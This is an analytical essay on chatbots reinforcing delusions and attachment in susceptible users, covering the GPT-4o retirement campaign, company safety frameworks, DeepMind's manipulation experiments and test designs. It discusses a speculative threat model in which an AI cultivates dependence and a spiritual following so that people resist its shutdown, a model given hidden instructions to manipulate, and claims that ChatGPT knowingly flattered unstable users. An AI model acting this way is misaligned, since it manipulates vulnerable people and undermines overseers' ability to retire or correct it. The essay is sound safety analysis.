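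Lopez recorded 115 cases and guessed that the total was between about 2,000 and tens of thousands. Lopez searched for accounts that fitted the pattern, so the cases don't show how many people tried a seed and lost interest. Lopez also had few complete conversations, and in some of those the user had begun with somebody else's seed. This makes it hard to tell how much came from the model and how much from people who wanted a mystical companion. Lopez's impression that most of these relationships were harmful isn't based on health data.

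Whether a following like this keeps growing depends on how many new followers each one brings in. If the average is $R$ and stays below 1, then $n$ initial followers lead to a total of

$$\frac{n}{1-R}$$

With 1,000 initial followers, the total is 2,000 if $R$ is 0.5 and 10,000 if it is 0.9. If $R$ is above 1, the following grows until no receptive people are left. Lopez saw activity fall noticeably in August 2025, when OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT for a few days. If seeds had been spreading well from person to person regardless of the model, losing one model should have mattered less. The decline suggests that $R$ was below 1 and that GPT-4o had been producing most of the new cases.

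When OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, it removed GPT-4o. Users campaigned against the removal, and OpenAI restored the model. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) collected 61,846 original posts with the hashtag #keep4o from August 2025 to March 2026. The posts came from 6,270 accounts and had received more than 58 million views. That is about one account for every 128,000 of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users.

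The campaign delayed GPT-4o's retirement but didn't prevent it. OpenAI removed the model from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026 after about two weeks' notice, even though posting reached its highest level around that date. Keeping an old model available for six months was also a fairly small concession, so it doesn't show that a company would keep a model running after finding it dangerous.

Researchers disagree about what motivated the campaigners. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) suggests treating the campaign as grief over a lost attachment instead of a rational judgement that the new model was less capable. It cites a researcher's warning that a model tuned for emotional rapport can lead its users to oppose its retirement. Wu's results are more mixed. Of the 22,879 posts that gave a reason, 37% mentioned trust or an ongoing relationship, 29% appealed to users' rights and 28% said there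 was no equivalent replacement. (A post could give two reasons.) People make the last two complaints about discontinued software too. Wu used GPT-4o mini to sort the posts, and people who post under a campaign hashtag may differ from those who quietly missed the model.

Counting posts can also exaggerate the number of devoted users. The accounts Wu studied averaged almost ten posts each. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) analysed 1,482 English posts from the first days of the campaign, including some by organisations and automated accounts. These studies also don't show that GPT-4o organised the campaign or asked for it. People who had grown attached to the model could have decided for themselves that they wanted to keep it.

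Protecting an AI against a government or a determined company would take far more support. *The Memetic Cocoon Threat Model*, a speculative forum post, describes a hypothetical AI that can shape beliefs on a large scale but can't seize physical infrastructure without a serious risk that humans will shut it down. Its safest strategy is to make many people unwilling to lose it. Devotees alone wouldn't be enough, because opponents could easily discredit them as fanatics. The AI would also need supporters with other motives, so it would spread a spiritual message that people could interpret in different ways. Believers would take it literally, more moderate supporters would treat it as a metaphor for a prosperous partnership with AI, and the most cynical would conclude that the AI was going to win anyway and that they might as well benefit.

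In this scenario, the susceptible minority only starts a movement whose success depends on people who aren't especially susceptible. The share of users with delusions is therefore a poor measure of the danger. It would be more useful to track how many ordinary people and businesses would lose something if the AI were switched off. The post scores that dependence 8 out of 10 for how much it favours the threat, but scores the protection provided by any movement around a particular AI only 2 out of 10. Both scores are the writer's guesses.

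The post admits that the scenario requires AI to spend a long time at an intermediate level of ability, and one AI, or very few, to be far ahead of the rest. If there were many capable rivals, one would probably try a quicker route to power. The scenario also assumes that a patient AI could gather support without alarming anyone. The GPT-4o campaign is weak evidence for that, since OpenAI staff had noticed users' attachment and some criticised it publicly.

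### Is a push toward delusion a form of control?

The main objection to the more alarming routes is that people in crisis are poorly suited to carrying out a manipulator's plan. They are unpredictable, they believe different things from one another, and making someone delusional doesn't give the manipulator control over what they do.

To get somebody to carry out a particular act, the AI or its operator has to instil a belief that calls for it, keep the person well enough to do it, stop them from telling anyone, and keep them loyal until it is time to act. If each step had an independent 30% chance of success, all four would succeed about 0.8% of the time, slightly below the 1% in the access calculation. Psychosis could lower the odds further, because it often disturbs sleep and judgement and alarms the person's family.

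A delusion can also turn a user against the company that makes the AI. Tech Edition's *AI chatbots linked to rise in delusional thinking, report warns* describes a former civil servant in Northern Ireland who began using Grok for comfort after his cat died. Within weeks he believed that representatives of xAI, the company that makes Grok, were on their way to kill him, and he was found at 3 a.m. waiting for them with a hammer and a knife. Anyone who had knocked on his door might have been in danger, but it is hard to see how this could have served anyone's plan.

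The objection is strongest against the access route, which requires a particular person to take a particular action. It doesn't apply to personal harms, which don't require control, and it barely applies to violence in general, which harms its victims even if it serves nobody's purpose. Chail's case also shows that unpredictability has limits. Hilliard noted that even as Chail became psychotic, he made his purchases and preparations without revealing his purpose and never became disorganised. However, he had made his plan before he was ill, so his sticking to it doesn't show that he would have stuck to someone else's.

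Differences in users' beliefs are less of an obstacle to forming a following than they seem. Lopez found the same themes among people who had apparently arrived at them separately, and some were upset to discover that others had published "their" insights. If one model nudges thousands of people in a similar direction, they can end up sharing a cause without meeting. The GPT-4o campaigners also shared a goal, and most of them didn't need a delusion to adopt it. Attachment may therefore be more useful than psychosis to anyone who wants a following, because attached users can still work and argue, and they predictably want to keep the AI they are attached to.

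The essay on the If Anyone Builds It site offers a different reply. It drops the argument about persuasive power and argues that the cases matter because of what they reveal about AI motives. It explicitly does not predict large social harms from small ones. It argues that ChatGPT could explain why it is wrong to flatter someone on the edge of psychosis, but did it anyway, and kept doing it for months while OpenAI tried to stop it. The essay compares ChatGPT to a man named John who agrees that such flattery is harmful but keeps telling his unstable friends that they are geniuses. It would be unwise to give John great power, even if all of those friends would have become ill without him.

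This argument avoids the base-rate objection because it depends on how the model behaved, not on how many people it harmed. It also incorporates much of the case against steerability. *If Anyone Builds It* observes that when a hedge fund manager falls under ChatGPT's influence, the model doesn't try to get him to pay vulnerable people to chat with it more. A system with a consistent, strategic desire for delusional users would probably try something like that.

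The inference to motives is open to question, though. Training on user approval can produce flattery without any stranger drive. The essay itself mentions a man who escaped his delusion partly by consulting a second chatbot, which immediately recognised that the first one's claims were baseless. But journalists found that the second chatbot could be drawn into the same kind of delusion. This fits a model whose judgment gets worse in a long conversation at least as well as one that knows the claims are false and doesn't care.

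Newer models also reinforce delusions much less often, but the essay predicted that companies would suppress the visible problem and says this would leave its cause in place. Its view is therefore difficult to test with more cases of the same kind. A better test would be whether models trained to avoid this failure later behave badly in situations their developers hadn't anticipated. Even if the essay is right about motives, the 1% in the access calculation remains just as uncertain for today's chatbots. The forecast would change for more capable models, which might have their own reasons to try to raise that figure.

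## Choosing tests and safeguards for a small group

Nobody yet knows how often a chatbot could steer a susceptible person, but developers still have to decide what to test before releasing a model and how to protect its users. Their choices depend partly on which harms the law and their own policies require them to look for.

### How laws and company policies define the harm

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) requires extra safeguards for models that reach a set threshold for manipulation. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) no longer includes persuasion among the dangers the company tracks most closely. OpenAI's newer *Frontier Governance Framework* does cover manipulation, because the company wrote it to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. Article 5 of the EU's AI Act bans systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities. The European Commission's *Code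 of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) gives developers of the most advanced models a voluntary way to meet some of the Act's other requirements.

Suppose that a chatbot's flattery contributes to 1,000 separate breakdowns in a year, and that nobody intended any of them. The documents would treat this very differently:

| Document | Harm it covers | Would it cover the 1,000 breakdowns? |
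| --- | --- | --- |
| Google, Frontier Safety Framework | Misuse of a model's power to change beliefs and behaviour, with harm "at severe scale" | No, because nobody misused the model |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage; persuasion excluded | No |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | Strategic distortion of behaviour, such as election interference | Probably not |
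| AI Act, Article 5 | Exploiting a vulnerability due to age, disability or social or economic situation, where significant harm is likely | Possibly, case by case |
| European Commission, Code of Practice | Strategic distortion of beliefs or behaviour that targets large populations or powerful decision-makers | Probably not as manipulation, but perhaps as a risk to public health |

Google's threshold depends on the total expected harm, so in principle severe harm to a few people could count as much as mild harm to many. But the threshold applies only when someone deliberately misuses the model. For chemical and biological risks, Google also has a lower threshold for harm that is significant but not severe. It has no such threshold for manipulation, which it calls a new research area. Google recommends fairly light protection for the weights of a manipulative model, partly because society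 can defend itself against large-scale misuse. That is plausible for a propaganda campaign, which journalists can expose, but not for manipulation in private conversations.

OpenAI removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, when its recent models had already reached "medium" risk for it, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025). Under the new version, the company tracks a danger most closely only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI says persuasion doesn't meet these criteria and often needs society-wide solutions. Shyam Krishna of RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that the company might treat persuasion as a broader social and regulatory issue instead of a core risk.

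A policy about catastrophes can reasonably leave out harms that build up slowly. If chatbots raised a country's suicides by 500 a year, the total would take years to reach the thousands, and the company could change its model in the meantime. But another policy has to cover those deaths. In October 2025 OpenAI added emotional reliance and mental health emergencies to its standard tests for new models, but it did not announce a minimum score for release.

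The Frontier Governance Framework sets risk levels for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, but not for manipulation. OpenAI thinks it can often address manipulation better by monitoring use after release than by testing beforehand. This makes sense for influence campaigns, because the same paragraph could come from a propagandist or a student. But researchers can test how a model responds to vulnerable users before anyone is at risk, so the argument for monitoring over testing is weaker for this group.

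Article 5 comes closest to addressing the threat to a small susceptible group, because it protects individuals and applies even if the harmful effect was not the system's objective. But a lonely person with no diagnosis may not have one of the vulnerabilities it lists. A regulator would also have to show that the system was likely to cause significant harm, and it is difficult to separate a chatbot's effect from that of an existing illness.

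According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, developers who follow the Code of Practice must always assess harmful manipulation and should look for other risks to public health. How they should do this is still unsettled. CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation* reports that a taskforce of companies that signed the code has discussed how to identify manipulation scenarios.

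### What Google DeepMind's study measured

Akbulut and colleagues ran nine experiments on Google's Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 participants in Britain, the United States and India. King (2026) writes in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* that Google bases its manipulation tests on such experiments, but warns that laboratory results don't necessarily predict behaviour elsewhere.

Participants first gave their view on a public policy, divided an imaginary sum of money between two investment funds, or chose between two food supplements. About a third then read cards that favoured one option. The others talked for at least five turns with Gemini, which followed hidden instructions to promote one option. Those instructions also called for manipulative techniques, such as appeals to fear, with half of these participants and prohibited deception with the other half.

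The table shows how many participants switched to the promoted option, among those who had started out preferring the other one:

| Topic | Cards | Gemini with a hidden goal | Gemini with a hidden goal and manipulative techniques |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Public policy | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Investments | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Supplements | 46% | 41% | 55% |

In the policy experiments, the instruction to manipulate raised the share of replies with manipulative content from 8.8% to 30.3%, but the small increase in switching was not statistically significant. Gemini had its largest effect on investments. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that conversation may have helped people engage with the technical details, so some of that effect could come from ordinary explanation.

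These percentages are more informative than an average shift, but they don't show how many people moved a long way. A participant who went from 49 to 51 on the 100-point scale counts as having switched, just like one who went from 5 to 95. The study's other measure of belief counts people who moved at least half of the remaining distance toward the end of the scale they already favoured, so someone who started at 98 would need to move only one point. The researchers could use the same data to report how many people in each group moved 50 points or more.

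Results in India differed significantly from those in Britain or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons. If findings from one country don't reliably apply to ordinary people in another, they are even less likely to apply to people in crisis.

### A test procedure for the worst-affected users

Testers should begin by writing down what counts as a failure and who belongs to the group, using signs that are visible before any harm occurs. One generic "vulnerable user" is not enough. In Weilnhammer and colleagues' simulations, chatbots generally did best with users who had obsessive-compulsive disorder, but did worse when those users wanted to depend on the chatbot or get help with a risky plan. A test that leaves out susceptible users can miss the problem completely, as the standard benchmarks did with the models that learned to target gullible people.

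Clinicians should then help write long, realistic conversations. Twenty-seven clinicians rated 488 exchanges from Weilnhammer and colleagues' simulations and judged about 80% of them broadly plausible or genuine. But the simulated conversations lasted at most 10 turns, while some real ones run to hundreds of messages. Short tests are particularly likely to miss the worst replies to users with mania or psychosis, because the chatbots' behaviour worsened fastest in simulations of those users.

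Simulated users can also make a model look worse than it is. When Akbulut and colleagues replaced their human participants with simulated ones, Gemini's replies contained manipulative content more than twice as often (64.5% compared with 30.3% when it was told to manipulate). Testers should therefore compare their simulations with real conversations that users have agreed to share.

The language models that score the replies also need checking. In Weilnhammer and colleagues' study, two such judges' scores for whole conversations had a correlation of 0.91, but two models can agree because they make the same mistakes. On single exchanges, the correlation between a judge's scores and the clinicians' was only 0.49, though the clinicians agreed with one another even less (0.41). Akbulut and colleagues' judge was 95% accurate on clear examples of manipulation but matched human labels only 57% of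 the time on difficult ones, where a sycophantic reply is easiest to mistake for a kind one.

Every test conversation needs a matched control, in which someone without signs of vulnerability makes the same request. Comparing the two helps detect whether a model targets vulnerable users, and also shows whether it overreacts to them. A model that answers every sad message with a helpline number could pass a test for harmful replies but be no help to a widow who only wants to talk about her husband.

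Testers should report the worst results as well as the mean. If a model fails 1% of the time with each of 29 groups of users and 40% of the time with one other group, its average failure rate is only 2.3%. But the worst result among 30 groups will look bad partly by chance, so testers should repeat that test with new conversations. They also need enough conversations with each group. Weilnhammer and colleagues ran three for each combination of user and chatbot, which is enough to compare chatbots overall. But for a single combination, three conversations without a failure are compatible with a failure rate as high as 63%.

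After release, the company should count the users who receive harmful replies as well as the replies themselves. OpenAI estimates that its October 2025 update cut undesirable replies in real mental health conversations by 65%. If the rate fell from 10% to 3.5% and a user in crisis received 50 relevant replies, that user's chance of getting at least one undesirable reply would fall only from 99% to 83%, assuming failures are independent.

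### What a clean result cannot rule out

Suppose a model completes 1,000 independent test conversations without a single failure. Its true failure rate $p$ could still be above zero, since a model that rarely fails will often pass 1,000 tests in a row. The usual 95% upper limit is the failure rate at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

$$(1-p)^{1000} = 0.05$$

This gives $p \approx 0.003$, or 0.3%. If each of the 560,000 weekly users with possible signs of psychosis or mania has one such conversation, the model could fail in up to about 1,700 of those conversations every week. The real number may be zero, but the test can't show that.

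If no test conversation fails, dividing 3 by the number of conversations gives an approximate upper limit on the failure rate, with 95% confidence. Testers would need about 17,000 conversations without a failure to show that there are fewer than 100 failures a week, and about 168,000 to show that there are fewer than 10. Automated simulations can produce that many conversations, but clinicians can't read them all.

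The calculation assumes that the tests are independent and resemble real use. If the 1,000 conversations are 100 scenarios with ten slightly different wordings each, and the wording hardly matters, they provide little more evidence than 100 tests. The upper limit then rises to about 3%, or roughly 16,500 failures a week. Deliberately difficult tests lower the limit, because a model that passes them probably fails less often in ordinary conversations. But even a large number of tests won't cover a kind of user the testers didn't think to include.

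### Changing the model for everyone

Since testing can't find every failure, a safeguard that works without identifying the user has an advantage. OpenAI's October 2025 update is an example of this approach, which Rose called the population strategy. The updated model scored 92% for acceptable replies in difficult mental health conversations, up from 27% for the August version. On conversations about emotional reliance, the score rose from 50% to 97%, according to OpenAI.

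Other comparisons suggest a smaller improvement. Clinicians found 39% fewer undesirable replies in mental health conversations than with the older GPT-4o, and OpenAI estimated a 65% reduction in real traffic. These figures come from different conversations and starting points, so they don't contradict each other. The estimate for real traffic is the most relevant, but it depends on how well OpenAI's classifiers find the conversations in question.

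Changing the model helps people who hide their distress, without requiring a record of who they are. But one style of reply can't suit everyone. Reassurance comforts most worried people, yet it can make obsessive-compulsive disorder worse if the person keeps seeking it. The model has to detect this problem and respond differently.

### Detecting risk across conversations

Signs of danger may be spread over several conversations. On Monday a user might mention wanting to die, and on Thursday the same user might ask an innocent-sounding question about medicine doses. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) introduced safety summaries, short notes about earlier warning signs. A specially trained model writes them, and ChatGPT uses them only when they are relevant to a serious safety concern. OpenAI says it keeps them for a limited time but doesn't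 say how long.

The company tested these changes on difficult simulated cases. Within a single long conversation, safe responses improved by 50% in cases of suicide and self-harm and by 16% in cases of harm to others. Across several conversations, they improved by 39% and 52% respectively with GPT-5.5 Instant, which was ChatGPT's default model at the time.

OpenAI didn't publish the starting rates, which makes these results hard to interpret. If safe responses rose by half from 60%, unsafe ones fell from 40% to 10%, but if they rose by half from 20%, unsafe ones fell only from 80% to 70%. If OpenAI means a relative increase, the earlier model gave an unsafe response in at least a third of these deliberately hard cases, because a 50% increase from a safe rate above 67% would exceed 100%.

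The summaries scored an average of 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy, over more than 4,000 evaluations. A minority could still have been badly wrong. If scores run from 1 to 5 and every summary got either a 1 or a 5, about one in six got a 1. A mistaken summary about a crime novelist could lead ChatGPT to treat ordinary research as suspicious in later conversations. OpenAI found no meaningful difference in users' preferences between replies with and without the summaries, but that comparison would probably also miss a problem affecting very few people.

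For now, safety summaries cover only suicide, self-harm and harm to others. A man who becomes more convinced each night that his neighbours are spying on him is outside their scope until he talks about hurting himself or them.

### Limiting long sessions

Limits on use could protect people whose risk comes mainly from how much they talk to a chatbot. These limits can be applied without diagnosing anyone, and a limit at night might also protect sleep. OpenAI introduced reminders to take a break during long sessions, but hasn't reported whether people who see them stop chatting, sleep more or feel better.

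Time limits reduce total use. A limit on conversation length makes the user start a new conversation, which removes the earlier messages that may be leading the model to agree, although memory features can bring some of them back. In Weilnhammer and colleagues' simulations, intervening when a conversation first began to escalate reduced worrying behaviour, which suggests a well-timed interruption may help more than a fixed cut-off after two hours.

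A strict limit that ends a conversation with a suicidal user may remove the only support that person is willing to use, and a determined user can open another app. Break reminders avoid these problems, but the people who most need a break may be the most likely to dismiss them.

### Involving another person

OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a feature that lets an adult user name one other adult, such as a friend or relative, who must accept the invitation within a week. If automated systems detect a serious risk of self-harm, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact and suggests ways for the user to get in touch first. Trained reviewers then decide whether to notify the contact, and aim to do so in under an hour. The notification says that self-harm came up in a worrying way, but includes no details of the conversation. OpenAI acknowledges that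 a notification may not always reflect what the person is going through.

A friend can do things that ChatGPT can't, such as visit, remove dangerous objects or drive someone to hospital. But OpenAI published no figures on how many people signed up for the feature, how often reviewers sent notifications or how often those reviewers were right. The feature works only for people who turn it on, and the most isolated users may have nobody to name. It also covers only self-harm, so it wouldn't alert the family of someone who was delusional or manic but not suicidal.

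Human review is also hard to scale. If 1% of the 1.2 million weekly users with signs of suicidal planning had enrolled, and each needed one ten-minute review, the reviews would take 2,000 hours a week, or 50 full-time jobs. At 20% enrolment, they would take 1,000 full-time jobs.

### Missed cases, false alarms and consent

Because positive predictive value is often low for rare conditions, the right response to a flag depends on what a mistake would cost. If acting on a real case does an amount of good $b$, and acting on a false alarm does an amount of harm $c$, a safeguard does more good than harm when the chance that the case is real is above

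$$\frac{c}{b+c}$$

Suppose that gently asking a user whether they are safe does 50 times as much good in a real case as it does harm in a false alarm. Asking is then worthwhile even if only 2% of flags are correct. If an unwanted call to a relative does as much harm as a needed one does good, more than 50% of flags must be correct for calling to be worthwhile. The classifier in the earlier example, whose flags were right 39% of the time, would be good enough for the question but not for the call. A company can therefore use a sensitive classifier to decide when ChatGPT should be more careful, and a much stricter one to decide when to involve anyone else.

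Privacy also affects safety. People tell chatbots things they wouldn't tell a doctor, partly because they don't expect consequences. If they come to fear that a dark joke will reach their parents or employer, some will stop mentioning suicide. The classifier would then miss more cases, and those users would lose any help the chatbot could have given them. Withholding the transcript from the contact reduces this risk, but OpenAI's reviewers still have to look into the situation.

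Paternalism is a harder problem. Adults are entitled to hold strange beliefs, spend whole evenings with a chatbot and refuse help. A company that treats every unusual religious experience as a symptom will insult far more people than it protects. But someone in a manic episode may reject help they would have wanted a week earlier. Letting people choose their safeguards while they are well partly resolves the conflict. A woman with bipolar disorder could ask ChatGPT in advance to challenge sudden business plans and to contact her sister if she stops sleeping. The trusted contact feature already works this way for self-harm, and developers could extend it to mania and psychosis.

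Choices made in advance don't help people who have never been ill, and these are also the people a company knows least about. The best available protection for them is a model that doesn't reinforce delusions.

### Testing without endangering vulnerable people

The susceptible users whom the claim concerns are the hardest to study. Akbulut and colleagues consider it indefensible to cause real harm in an experiment, so they used invented funds and supplements, and small sums of money. A Google DeepMind ethics committee chaired by independent academics supervised the work. At the end, participants watched a video explaining the deception and had to pass a quiz on it.

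Such a debriefing might not be enough for somebody with paranoia. Learning that a charity was fake and that the chatbot had secret instructions could confirm their fears. Yet leaving vulnerable people out of all research also harms them, because companies then design safeguards using evidence from people who don't need that protection.

Researchers can learn a lot without exposing anyone to manipulation. Chat logs and medical records may reveal failures that no tester would have thought of, but only after the harm has occurred. Simulations put nobody at risk and allow exact comparisons, but they show only how the chatbot behaves, not how it affects people. People who have recovered from a crisis can help researchers judge those effects by marking the replies in simulated conversations that would have drawn them in.

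Volunteers who are currently unwell could also take part in studies of protective measures, with their own clinicians involved. Half could get a chatbot that researchers expect to be safer, while the others keep the version they already use. This is much easier to justify than giving people with psychosis a more flattering chatbot to see how many get worse, which would be wrong.

A staged rollout, in which a random share of users get a new model first, could serve as the large randomised trial proposed earlier. If a tenth of users got the model, the first week would include about 56,000 of the 560,000 users with possible signs of psychosis or mania. Detecting a fall from 1% to 0.8% in the share of these users who receive a harmful reply takes about 35,000 of them in each group, so one week could be enough.

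A model that looks safer in simulations may still be worse with real users, so the company should start with a much smaller group and decide beforehand what result would make it withdraw the model. Companies already compare models on millions of users to see which one people prefer, usually without asking each user for permission. A trial that tracks signs of crisis should follow stricter rules, including review by an outside ethics board, separate consent before anyone links conversations to medical records, and a commitment to publish the results even if the new model does worse.
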